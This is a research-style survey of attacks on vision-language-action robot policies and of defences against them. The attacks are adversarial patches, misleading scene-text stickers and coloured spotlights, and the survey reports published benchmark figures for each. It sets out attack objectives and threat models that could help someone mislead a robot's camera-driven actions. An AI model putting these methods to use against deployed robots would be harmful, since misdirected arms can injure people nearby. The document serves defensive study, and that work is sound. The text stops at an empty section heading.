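# Defending vision-language-action robot policies against adversarial patches and misleading scene text

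## How the policies work and how a patch or a printed word misleads them

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", to robot actions. Developers start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes such policies as becoming the dominant design for general-purpose robots, replacing older systems with separate modules for perception, planning and control.

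When one network turns camera images into motion, anyone who can change the images can change the motion without access to the robot's software. An adversarial patch is a bounded image region, often printable, whose content an attacker has optimised to make a model err. A scene text attack, also called a typographic attack, places readable words in the camera's view that make a model mistake an object or a task for something else. Researchers have proposed defences against both, but they disagree about whether a defence belongs in the policy's training, the camera image, a comparison with other sensors, or limits on the arm that apply regardless of the camera image.

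### One control step

The usual test subject is OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters, which its developers trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write one of its control steps as a single equation:

y = f_act( f_llm( [ f_prj( f_v(x) ), tok(c) ] ) )

Here x is the camera image, c the instruction and y the action, and the functions are applied from the innermost outwards. In *OpenVLA* (2024), the vision encoder f_v divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into small squares and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. OpenVLA uses two encoders side by side, DINOv2 mostly for spatial detail and SigLIP for meaning. A small network, the projector f_prj, converts the embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model f_llm, a version of Llama 2, processes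 these image tokens together with the instruction tokens, tok(c), and the output stage f_act turns the result into a movement.

The movement consists of seven numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its orientation, and the last opens or closes it. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins, and these bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The model can then output a movement the same way it outputs text, one token at a time. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

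Several later policies drop the tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) rebuilt OpenVLA's output stage to predict continuous values directly for eight future steps at once, a sequence called an action chunk. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, raised average success on a standard simulation benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1% and generates actions 26 times as fast. π0 and π0.5 also output continuous chunks, but they use flow matching, in which a separate "action expert" attached to the language model transforms random noise into a chunk (summarised in *Pri4R*, 2026).

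Each action token comes with a probability for each of the 256 bins, so a defence can measure the policy's uncertainty or check whether two versions of an image produce the same token. With continuous outputs, a defence must set a threshold for how far apart two actions can be and still count as the same. Executing actions in chunks also lengthens the time between images, so one misleading frame can affect several movements. Kim and colleagues execute all eight actions before the next image, and a policy based on π0.5 in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) executes five of the ten it predicts. Errors compound with either kind of output, because a wrong movement changes the scene in the next image.

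### A patch in the image

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define the attacked image by the formula

v ⊕ δ = (1 − p) ⊙ v + p ⊙ δ

where v is the clean image, δ the patch, and p a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the picture stays as it was, and inside it the patch replaces the picture completely. Older adversarial attacks add faint noise to every pixel, which requires access to the camera's data; a patch requires a printer. Xu and colleagues use patches of 50 × 50 pixels in images of 224 × 224, about 5% of the area. Lu and colleagues add two conditions to the formula. The patch's area must stay below a fixed budget, and its position, skew and rotation vary at random from step to step, so that a single patch has to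 work wherever it appears.

Five attacks recur in tests of defences, and they differ in what they try to disturb. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, devised three of them, all directed at the action itself:

- The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) aims at large errors. One bin corresponds to a change of only about 0.007, so tipping the policy into a neighbouring bin hardly moves the arm. UADA instead pushes a number towards whichever end of its range lies farther from the correct value.
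- The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) concerns only the three position numbers and aims to turn the gripper's direction of travel away from the right one.
- The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) aims at an action of the attacker's choosing. In the published tests that action was zero on selected coordinates, which shortened the arm's movement along the targeted axis.

The other two attacks target earlier stages of the policy rather than its actions. The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), from Xu and colleagues, is designed to make the encoder's output for the patched image as different as possible from its output for the clean one, and to break the match between image and instruction. UPA-RFAS, from Lu and colleagues, is designed to work on policies that the attacker has never had access to. (Here "UPA" stands for Universal Patch Attack, not the position-aware attack above.)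 It also disturbs image features, and is meant to pull the instruction's attention onto the patch and give the patch a meaning that conflicts with the instruction.

None of these five chooses which object the robot mishandles. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes that choice from steering a policy towards a chosen action.

A patch covering 5% of an image is enough to mislead the policy because training determines which embeddings visual patterns produce only for the kind of pictures in the training data. An attacker can search the patterns that never occurred there for one that changes the embeddings a lot. The language model then spreads the effect beyond the patch through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. Xu and colleagues mapped this attention in OpenVLA. On clean images, attention from the instruction's words went to the arm and the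 relevant objects, and a patch of random noise left that pattern largely intact. With an EDPA patch in the corner, attention concentrated on the patch.

The appearance of some patches suggests which features are fragile. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of theirs looked like the joints of a robot arm, and suspected that the training data covers too few robots and camera positions. Xu and colleagues saw the same resemblance and proposed that the vision encoder has overfitted to robot arms, which appear in every training picture and fill much of it. They point out that π0, which was trained on wrist-camera images from the start, withstands EDPA better than OpenVLA does, but this is weak support because the two policies differ in many other ways. The patches of Lu and colleagues work without looking like an arm, so resembling one is at most one of the ways a patch can work.

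### A word in the scene

Suppose a household robot is told to fetch a cup, and a visitor has left a sticker with the word "cup" beside a bottle. The robot detects the bottle, and the image crop around it includes the sticker. When the vision model compares the crop with the word "cup", the printed letters raise the similarity, so the robot brings back the bottle.

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested attacks of this kind in a simulated home. The stickers succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and the robot's mistake persisted after the sticker was out of view because the software stored the false label in a map of the room. The robot completed only a small fraction of its tasks to begin with, so the experimenters could attribute a failure to the sticker in only those 59 of 1,199 episodes. They had also added the vision-language model CLIP to name objects, because the robot's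 original detector does not match pictures against text and would have ignored the sticker. The 67.8% figure therefore describes one vulnerable type of system and is weak evidence about household robots in general.

CLIP is vulnerable to printed words because its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. Text visible in an image therefore activates some of the same features as the thing it names, which compete with the features of the object itself. Unlike a patch, which depends on patterns that mean nothing to a person, a sticker exploits the ability to read, which the developers wanted and which a robot needs to tell two identical jars apart by their labels. An attacker using a sticker doesn't need to optimise anything, only to make a plausible guess about what the robot will have to fetch.

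It is less certain how far this applies to a VLA. Iranmanesh and Liu note that SigLIP, one of OpenVLA's two encoders, is also vulnerable to typographic attacks. The other, DINOv2, was trained on images alone. Most other experiments with text in the scene have tested systems in which a vision-language model makes a decision and separate software carries it out. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used misleading signs against models that guide drones and cars, including a real robotic vehicle. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 5,670 trials in which a model received one overhead photograph of a sorting task and returned a plan, but no arm moved. These results show that printed words can change a model's decision, but they do not measure how strongly words affect a network that outputs movements directly.

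### What the attacker knows and controls

Published patch attacks mostly make the same assumptions about what the attacker can do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) assumes that the attacker can place one patch of limited size, with any content, in the robot's field of view, but cannot alter the policy's parameters, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. Several defences depend on these limits. If the attacker cannot tamper with the joint sensors or the robot's known geometry, a defence can check the camera against them.

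Attackers' knowledge of the policy varies much more. UADA, UPA and TMA are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the full policy and can compute how each pixel affects the action. EDPA needs only the parameters of the encoders. UPA-RFAS is a black-box attack on its final victim, because the attacker optimises the patch on one available policy, the surrogate, and then uses it on another. This can work because related policies represent images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that a single linear map from the surrogate's features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also considers another black-box setting, in which the attacker can submit images to the victim and observe the resulting actions.

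White-box access is a realistic assumption because anyone can download OpenVLA's weights for free, and a company that adapts such a policy to its own robot starts from a network that any attacker can study. An attacker may also know the defence and optimise against it, which is a harder test than any of the five original attacks.

### LIBERO and the undefended baseline

Most of the numbers in this field come from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm performs tasks such as moving bowls and opening drawers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and researchers who study attacks later adopted it. They commonly use four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate and can identify the right bowl only by its location. The Object suite changes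 the item to pick up, the Goal suite changes the task but keeps the objects and their layout, and the Long suite uses longer tasks with several steps.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It succeeds if every goal condition, such as the bowl being on the plate, is true in the simulator before time runs out. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* lists limits of 220 steps for Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. Clean success is the share of rollouts that succeed without an attack, and attacked success is the share that succeed under one. Researchers testing a defence have to report both, because a method that helps attacked rollouts succeed may make clean ones fail.

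Any sticker hides part of the scene, which can itself lower the policy's success rate. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that masking the target object, the robot or the background lowers success, and that masking the robot lowers OpenVLA's success more than masking the target does. Careful experiments therefore also report the success rate with a control patch of the same size, filled with random noise or plain grey. Only the loss beyond what this control patch causes is due to the adversarial patch's optimised content.

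Xu and colleagues ran 500 rollouts per suite on OpenVLA and averaged over three repetitions. Converted from failure rates to success rates, in per cent, their results without any defence are:

| Suite | Clean | Random noise | UADA | UPA | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 | 65.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Object | 88.0 | 60.8 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Goal | 73.1 | 62.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
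| Long | 51.9 | 25.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 74.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

OpenVLA fails nearly every task under these patches. Wang and colleagues also found that average failure rose from 23.5% on clean images to as much as 100%. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) again reported 0% success for the undefended policy under UADA. The two early studies differ on the control. Noise lowered OpenVLA's success by 21 points in the table above, but by only about 5 points in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who chose positions where the patch covered neither objects nor robot. Placement may explain part of the gap. Researchers who test a defence using a control from another experiment can misjudge their result by a wide margin.

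Success rates also don't show how the arm moves. A rollout counts as failed whether the arm stalls or swings across the table, although only the swing is likely to hurt somebody. Wang and colleagues compared UADA with a simpler attack that only makes the predicted tokens wrong. With the patch aimed at one coordinate, both attacks produced 99.8% failure in simulation, but the average deviation was 21.0% of the maximum possible under UADA and 14.1% under the simpler attack.

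The effect was smaller on a real arm. Wang and colleagues' UADA patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials, with a fixed camera looking over the robot's shoulder. The newer policies also hold up better against some attacks. Xu and colleagues' EDPA attack, with a separate patch in each of two camera views, reduced average task success from 97.2% to 35.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 85.4% to 53.9% for π0. But in UPA-RFAS, a patch that Lu and colleagues optimised on OpenVLA cut task success for a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25% to 5.75%. OpenVLA-OFT descends from OpenVLA, which makes it an easier target for transfer than an unrelated policy would be.

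### Where a defence can stand

The places where a defense could go follow the order of the control step. A defender can change the encoder or the whole policy through adversarial fine-tuning, which trains it further on attacked images until it behaves as it does on clean ones. This adds no computation to each control step, but the protection depends on which attacks appeared in training.

A defender can clean the policy's input without changing the policy. Purification finds suspect parts of the camera image and alters them before the policy receives it. Zhu and colleagues point out that the gripper and the object in hand also attract strong attention, so a region that dominates the policy's response may be the one it needs most. A defender can also cover the image one region at a time and compare the resulting actions. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use such masks to derive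 a certificate, a proved statement that holds for every patch within a stated size, whatever its content.

The robot also has information that a sticker cannot change. Its measurements of its own joint positions and movement, called proprioception, indicate where the arm should appear in the image, and a second camera may have a clear view of whatever the patch disrupts in the first camera's image. Printed words need to be handled separately, because a label may look entirely normal and be there for good reason.

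The last place to defend the robot is between the policy and the motors. A safety filter there changes or blocks actions that would break a constraint on position, speed or force. The filter can keep the arm away from people without recognising an attack, but the task may still fail.

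## Training the policy on attacked images

A defender can retrain the policy to move the arm correctly while the patch is still in view. The system then doesn't have to detect the patch, judge whether it is hostile or guess what lies behind it. Retraining also adds nothing to the control step. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that their retrained version of π0 needed about 11 seconds of computation per rollout, much like the original. BYOVLA, which protects a policy by using outside models to repaint distracting parts of the image, took about 50 times as long.

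Training the policy on attacked images adds computation during training instead of while the robot is running. A patch can hold any pattern, so training can't cover every attack, and the defense's effectiveness depends largely on whether the policy also resists attacks that the developers left out.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training combines attack and defence in one problem, with one optimisation inside another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, state it for image models that an attacker disturbs with faint noise. For a patch and a VLA, the same objective becomes

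min_θ E [ max_δ L( π_θ(v ⊕ δ, c), y ) ]

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, v the clean image, δ the patch, c the instruction and y the correct action. The loss L measures how far the policy's action is from the correct one, and E takes the average over the training data. The inner part, max_δ, searches for the patch that causes the largest error, and the outer part, min_θ, adjusts the parameters to make that error as small as possible.

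Developers can only approximate the inner search. They compute how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, shift the pixels slightly to raise the loss, and repeat. Then they update the network, which makes the patch out of date because it exploited weaknesses of the old parameters. They therefore have to keep searching throughout training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical for training a large vision-language model from scratch. Developers usually fine-tune only the vision encoder instead and put it back into the otherwise unchanged model.

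### Fine-tuning the encoder against EDPA

Xu and colleagues took this shortcut with OpenVLA, which had resisted their EDPA patches worst of the three policies they attacked. Their loss contains no actions at all. It compares the encoder under training, E, with a frozen copy of the original, E₀:

α ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α) ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

The left term keeps the features of clean images where they were. The right term pulls the features of a patched image towards those the original encoder computed for the same image without the patch. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so both terms count equally. They treat the projector as part of the encoder, so the features in the formula are the ones the language model receives. If the training works, the language model receives the kind of input it was trained on, whether or not the image has a patch, and needs no retraining.

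The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the original encoder and a patch of random pixels.
2. Draw a batch of images and instructions from the robot recordings.
3. Change the patch by one small step that makes it disrupt the features more, using EDPA's own objective.
4. Put the patch into the images and update the encoder by one step to reduce the loss above.
5. Repeat from step 2. After every 1,000 iterations, throw the patch away and begin again from random pixels.

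The encoder is updated after every change to the patch, so it trains on all the intermediate patches, from plain noise to well-optimised ones. The resets keep it from learning to resist only one particular patch, but they also limit how well the training patches can be optimised. A patch receives at most 1,000 updates before a reset, whereas Xu and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 for the patches they built as attacks. The encoder may never have trained on a patch as refined as those it later faced.

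The recordings also do not specify where the objects are, so a training patch sometimes covers the object the robot has to pick up. The right term then trains the encoder to produce the features of an object it cannot see. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the encoder worse.

### Results on optimised patches

These are the success rates of OpenVLA with the fine-tuned encoder, in per cent, again converted from failure rates:

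| Suite | Clean | Random noise | UADA | UPA | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.1 | 80.6 | 34.6 | 53.4 | 60.6 |
| Object | 82.7 | 84.0 | 41.2 | 56.1 | 41.4 |
| Goal | 77.2 | 77.0 | 8.4 | 31.7 | 26.1 |
| Long | 51.0 | 49.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| Average | 73.3 | 72.9 | 21.7 | 38.6 | 34.2 |
| Average without the defence | 74.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

EDPA made every rollout fail before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it makes 39% of rollouts fail on Spatial and 91% on Long, with the other two suites in between. With a patch of random noise, the success rate is now within half a percentage point of the rate on clean images. Covering 5% of the image therefore has little effect by itself now, and nearly all of the remaining drop in success under EDPA comes from the patch's optimised content.

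That loss is still large. UADA now does the most damage on every suite, although its lead over EDPA on Object is tiny, and it still causes 97% failure on Long. Training used only EDPA patches, so any resistance to UADA and UPA had to carry over from that training. UADA plausibly remains strong because the training loss treats all feature errors alike. UADA's patches are optimized to change the action as much as possible, and a small remaining error in the right feature may be enough to do that.

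Clean success falls by only about 1.5 points on average, because a 4.1-point gain on Goal offsets much of the 3.8-point drop on Spatial and the 5.3-point drop on Object.

The table's usefulness as a security result depends on where the test patches came from. Xu and colleagues do not state, in the paper or on the project page, whether they optimised new patches against the fine-tuned encoder or reused those they had made against the original. If they reused them, the results apply to an attacker who does not know that the encoder has changed. They would then be an upper limit on how well the encoder does against anyone who downloads it and optimises new patches.

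Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that matching attacked features to clean ones gives limited protection, because stronger attacks target the match between image and text. They add a loss that pulls the attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. Their method did better than plain feature matching at image classification, captioning and visual question answering. The attacks in those tests were faint noise on ordinary photographs, so the results are a reason to try a similar loss on robot policies but don't show that it would work there.

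### Training the attention as well as the features

In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) raise a related objection that applies directly to robots. To grasp a cup, a policy depends on a few small regions of the image, mainly the gripper and the part of the cup it will close on. An encoder can keep the features of the whole scene roughly right while the action tokens draw their information from an adversarial patch. Their attack, VASA, optimizes patches to attract the action tokens' attention. OpenVLA failed every task under this attack, and success was still only 3.4% with an encoder fine-tuned by Xu and colleagues' method.

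Their own defence, Attention-Protective Fine-Tuning, also changes nothing except the vision encoder. A frozen copy of the policy, the teacher, processes four consecutive clean images. A second copy, the student, processes the same four with a VASA patch in them, and training penalises the student for four kinds of difference:

- its features point in a different direction from the teacher's;
- its action tokens spread their attention differently over the image;
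- the features of regions that matter to the instruction relate to one another differently;
- its attention shifts differently from one image to the next.

Yin and Zhang added the penalty on shifts because attention tended to stay on a patch once the patch had drawn it. The penalty on the spread of attention has the most weight.

They optimised new VASA patches with full access to the defended encoder, a step that Xu and colleagues leave unclear. OpenVLA succeeded in 74.1% of rollouts under these patches, compared with 76.7% on clean images. Under UADA, UPA and EDPA, it succeeded in 74% to 75%. On a real tabletop arm, the defence raised average success under attack across five tasks from 23.0% to 67.4%.

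If these numbers hold, training alone nearly solves the problem for OpenVLA, at least against these four attacks, but the results table gives some reason to doubt them. Many of its entries for Xu and colleagues' defence are identical to those they published, and several are in the wrong place. For example, the 43.9% failure rate on Object is for UPA in the original but appears under UADA in *VLAGuard*. The defended policy's clean failure rate is also exactly 0.1 points above the undefended policy's on all four suites, which would be very unlikely by chance given standard errors of 0.5 to 2 points. The test is well designed, but these problems make its result weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The real arm also succeeded in only 67.4% of attacked trials.

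### Training for noise, blur and faulty sensors

Most work on robust policies addresses ordinary disturbances such as a noisy camera, a dirty lens or a clumsily worded instruction. The experiments in *RobustVLA* and the two similar projects described after it include no optimised patches, but their results show how far robustness to one disturbance carries over to others.

Guo and colleagues tested π0 under 17 disturbances, which affected the camera image, the surroundings, the instruction or the action itself on its way to the motors. They then trained it with two additional losses. One searches for the small change to a demonstrated action that the policy fits worst, and trains on that changed action alongside the original. The other demands the same action whether or not something has disturbed the image or the instruction, because the task has not changed. At each training step, a rule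 picks the disturbance ω with the highest value of

r(ω) + a √( ln n / n_ω )

where r(ω) is the amount by which ω raises the loss, n the number of steps so far, n_ω the number of those steps that used ω, and a a constant. The rule favours disturbances that do a lot of harm, and the square root makes sure that neglected ones get another turn.

Average success across the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while clean success fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. The choice of disturbances mattered a great deal. Training π0 on randomly picked input disturbances, without the rest of the method, gave 61.8%, slightly worse than no extra training. The gains varied widely between disturbances. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels in the image, but only from 61.7% to 69.5% with shifted colours.

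Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, think it a mistake to train on clean and disturbed inputs at the same time. Clean images reward a policy for using fine detail, and disturbed ones reward it for ignoring detail, so the two pull the parameters in different directions. They train on disturbed inputs first, going from mild to severe, and on clean ones afterwards. Averaged over groups of disturbances, OpenVLA's success rates in per cent were:

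| Disturbance | Original | Mixed training | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, seen in training | 47.1 | 65.6 | 68.1 |
| Instruction, not seen in training | 44.9 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| Image, seen in training | 47.0 | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Image, not seen in training | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

The method helps mainly with instructions. For images, training in two stages is barely better than mixing, and the policy did not improve on disturbances it had not trained on. Success with one image disturbance, a small patch filled with noise, rose by 7.5 points to 57.8%. However, this patch resembles the control patches in attack experiments, so the result is not evidence about optimised patches.

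Training a policy against a disturbance may not protect it from a stronger version. With Xie and colleagues' training, OpenVLA succeeded in 65% of rollouts under Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, at the strength used in their main test. Their comparison with Guo and colleagues' *RobustVLA* used a different noise setting. In that comparison, OpenVLA succeeded in 1% of rollouts with Xie and colleagues' training and 60.9% with Guo and colleagues' training. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the stronger noise used in *RobustVLA*'s training. Under a change of colours, their own method did better, with 69.3% against 38.1%.

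Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *StableVLA* that a network trained on disturbed images tends to memorise particular noise patterns, and that training can't cover every pattern it might meet. In their measurements, much of the damage from noise arose in the projector between the vision encoder and the language model, so they redesigned the projector and trained it without any of the disturbances used in the test. The new part measures how the numbers that make up the image tokens vary together across the image. It lets through numbers that vary with many others, which probably describe objects, and suppresses those that vary on their own, as random noise should. An ordinary projector runs in parallel to preserve fine detail.

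At the highest severity of noise, blur, weather and similar effects, this raised success from 58.5% to 82.0% on Spatial and from 29.3% to 70.2% on Object. Fu and colleagues also tested a real robot with oil smeared on its camera lens and with a plastic cover over the lens. Averaged over these two conditions and artificial noise and blur, success in a pick-and-place task fell 17.5 points from its clean level, compared with 49.2 points for the same policy with an ordinary projector. They ran only ten trials per setting, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The design assumes that harmful input looks random, but an attacker could search for a patch whose features vary together just as an object's do.

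In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study deliberate disturbances, which brings their work closer to security. They simulated six physical attacks on cameras and two on microphones, confirmed them on real robots, and trained policies against them. They report better resistance to these disturbances with no loss of normal performance. Camera attacks still differ from patches, because they interfere with how the camera records the scene, while a patch is a physical object that a working camera records correctly.

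These experiments give little reason to expect that training on noise protects against optimised patches. Undefended OpenVLA already performs far better under noise patches than under optimised ones, so a policy can handle the average pattern and still fail on the worst. Training on optimised patches does seem to protect against noise, since Xu and colleagues trained on them and also got near-immunity to noise patches.

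### When the policy stops seeing colour

Training a policy to ignore what an attacker can change is risky because the task may depend on the same thing. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports a clear case, in which the attack is a coloured spotlight aimed at the workspace. An automated search chooses the spotlight's colour, brightness, height and width. In simulation, the attack cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open policy, from 81.2% to zero on the Spatial suite.

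The standard countermeasure is to vary the colours of the training images at random. Watanabe and colleagues varied hue over its full range, and saturation and brightness over wide ranges. On Spatial, the retrained policy succeeded in 79.4% of rollouts under normal light and 78.8% under the spotlight. This defence is almost perfect by the two measures that most studies report, clean and attacked success.

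With all colour removed from the images, the original policy's success rate on Spatial fell to zero, but the retrained policy still reached 80.1%. The retrained policy had stopped using colour. This had not shown up in the benchmark results because the tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart two objects that differ only in colour.

On a real arm, Watanabe and colleagues set exactly that task. The robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, depending on the instruction, in 80 trials per condition. The success rates in per cent were:

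| Policy | Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | No colour changes | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| SmolVLA | All colours varied | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| SmolVLA | Hue preserved | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| π0.5 | No colour changes | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| π0.5 | All colours varied | 40.0 | 47.5 |
| π0.5 | Hue preserved | 51.3 | 55.0 |

With all colours varied, SmolVLA lost 30 points in normal light with no attacker present. In about 90% of its failures, it grasped the wrong ball. That works out to 39 grasps of the right ball and 37 of the wrong one, about what random choice would produce.

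Their remedy, ChromaGuard, varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness as widely as before but never changes the hue, so a red ball in a training image may look pale or dark but never blue. Trained this way, SmolVLA did better than the original policy even in normal light, and its success rate fell by only about six points under the spotlight. In a harder version with red and pink objects, it succeeded in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under attack. In the task where colour made no difference, it resisted the spotlight exactly as well as the policy that had stopped using colour.

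The results for π0.5 are less informative because that policy hardly distinguished the two balls even before retraining, so there was little colour perception to lose or preserve. Watanabe and colleagues suspect this is due to its original training. ChromaGuard is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Watanabe and colleagues state a min-max objective but replace the inner search with random sampling, because the search would take too much computation, and they did not test an attacker who adapts the light while the robot moves.

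So the loss of colour was a flaw in one recipe, and developers could repair it once they knew which property the task needed. Patches are harder to handle this way because there is no single property, like hue, to preserve. The left term in Xu and colleagues' loss offers broader protection by tying all the features of a clean image, including colour, to those of the original encoder. It is unclear whether this preserves everything a robot needs. Their evidence is that clean success on LIBERO dropped only slightly, but in the spotlight experiments a policy lost its sense of colour and its success on the same benchmark fell by only two points.

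Patch training is most likely to harm the policy's ability to use small, densely printed areas. An encoder that learns to produce the same features with or without a patterned rectangle in the scene might also ignore a label. Developers could check for this before deployment by asking the robot to choose between two jars that differ only in their labels.

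## Removing the patch from the camera image

Some operators can't retrain their robot's policy, because the supplier won't share the parameters or because each new version would have to pass safety tests again. Purification leaves the policy unchanged and edits only the images it receives. An operator can add a purifier to a robot already in use and replace it when new attacks appear. Purification also preserves the policy's ability to distinguish colours and read labels, which retraining can weaken. However, it adds computation to the control loop, and any editing mistakes reach the policy as if they were part of the scene.

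### Locating, altering and passing on

A purifier locates the suspect part of the image, alters the pixels there, and passes the edited image to the policy. Altering the whole image equally hardly works, though it would remove the need to locate the patch. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two standard filters on OpenVLA in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their patch made 81.0% of rollouts fail without a filter, 79.2% when they compressed every image as a JPEG, and 80.2% when they blurred every image. CertVLA also avoids locating the patch, by covering the image with a fixed set of masks, but most purifiers have to find it.

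Researchers built most purifiers for image classifiers and object detectors, but editing mistakes matter more on a robot. A classifier can usually recognise a dog with one ear blacked out. But if a purifier covers the rim of a bowl that a robot arm has to grip, or covers the gripper itself, the task can fail even with no attacker present. Purifiers are also most likely to make mistakes in these areas, because the rim and gripper attract the policy's attention just as a patch does.

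The defense must also keep editing the camera image correctly, for up to 520 steps in LIBERO's longest tasks. A single failure can disrupt the steps that follow.

### Traces that a patch leaves in the image

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, rely on the fact that a patch comes from somewhere else. Their method needs no examples of attacks and combines two cues. One is the mutual information between neighbouring windows of the image:

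I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

The entropy H(A) measures how uncertain the pixel values in window A are, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once window B is known. The difference, H(A) − H(A | B), is large for adjacent pieces of a tabletop but very small for a patch and the table around it. PAD slides a window across the image and averages this difference over the four neighbours.

For its other cue, PAD compresses the image again as a JPEG and measures how much each pixel changes. Compression discards fine detail, so an area that has already lost its detail changes less. A patch with a different compression history from the rest of the picture therefore changes by a different amount.

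PAD combines the two maps with equal weight, keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated specks, which leaves a suspect area. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network, divides the image into regions with exact outlines, and PAD blacks out any region that lies more than half inside the suspect area. For one detector attacked with a printable patch, PAD raised mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 50.4% to 84.6%. The score on clean images stayed at 96.1%.

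The compression cue weakens when the patch is printed on paper, because one camera records the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues found that mutual information was the better cue for printed patches. Patches in LIBERO are pasted into simulated images, so PAD may perform better there than it would on a real arm.

Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, argue that methods like PAD miss small or irregular patches because the rest of the image drowns out their traces. Their method, APEX, first runs an object detector with its confidence threshold lowered to 0.1. It crops the image around everything the detector proposes and searches each crop separately, again with two maps:

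- The blur map measures mutual information on a blurred copy of the crop. Blurring removes most natural texture but leaves artificial blocks of colour standing out.
- The boundary map marks places where edges abruptly change direction or strength, at three different scales.

SAM again supplies the outlines. APEX fills the region by inpainting instead of painting it black. A network called LaMa continues the surrounding structure and texture across the gap. In tests on object detectors, APEX located 62% of one type of natural-looking patch, compared with 40% for PAD. It took 7 to 9 seconds per image on one graphics card. It also produced many false alarms on abstract paintings, whose irregular strokes resemble the texture of patches.

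These cues depend on the patch's appearance, which the attacker controls. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, measured how well several older image-only detectors separate attacked from clean LIBERO images. Their score is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against seven patch attacks on OpenVLA, a detector based on local entropy averaged between 0.93 and 0.98, and one based on unusual attention between 0.83 and 0.96. A detector based on sharp local gradients ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. Where it scored below 0.5, it tended to rate clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones, probably because many patches made for OpenVLA are fairly smooth.

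All three detectors fell to about 0.5 when the attack was a second, ordinary-looking robot arm in the scene. The arm has normal texture and edges, so image statistics can't reveal it. Wang, Xu and Li's method also uses the joint sensors, and it still detected the extra arm.

Purifiers can also raise false alarms by mistaking harmless objects for patches. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to purifiers' lack of semantic understanding, because statistics alone can't distinguish a patch from a visually busy object. They add a chain of reasoning about what each suspect region shows, and report twice the overall accuracy in locating patches. Their tests covered object detection and segmentation. A false alarm is likely to be more serious on a robot, because the object mistaken for a patch may be the one it has to pick up.

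### Probing the policy's sensitivity

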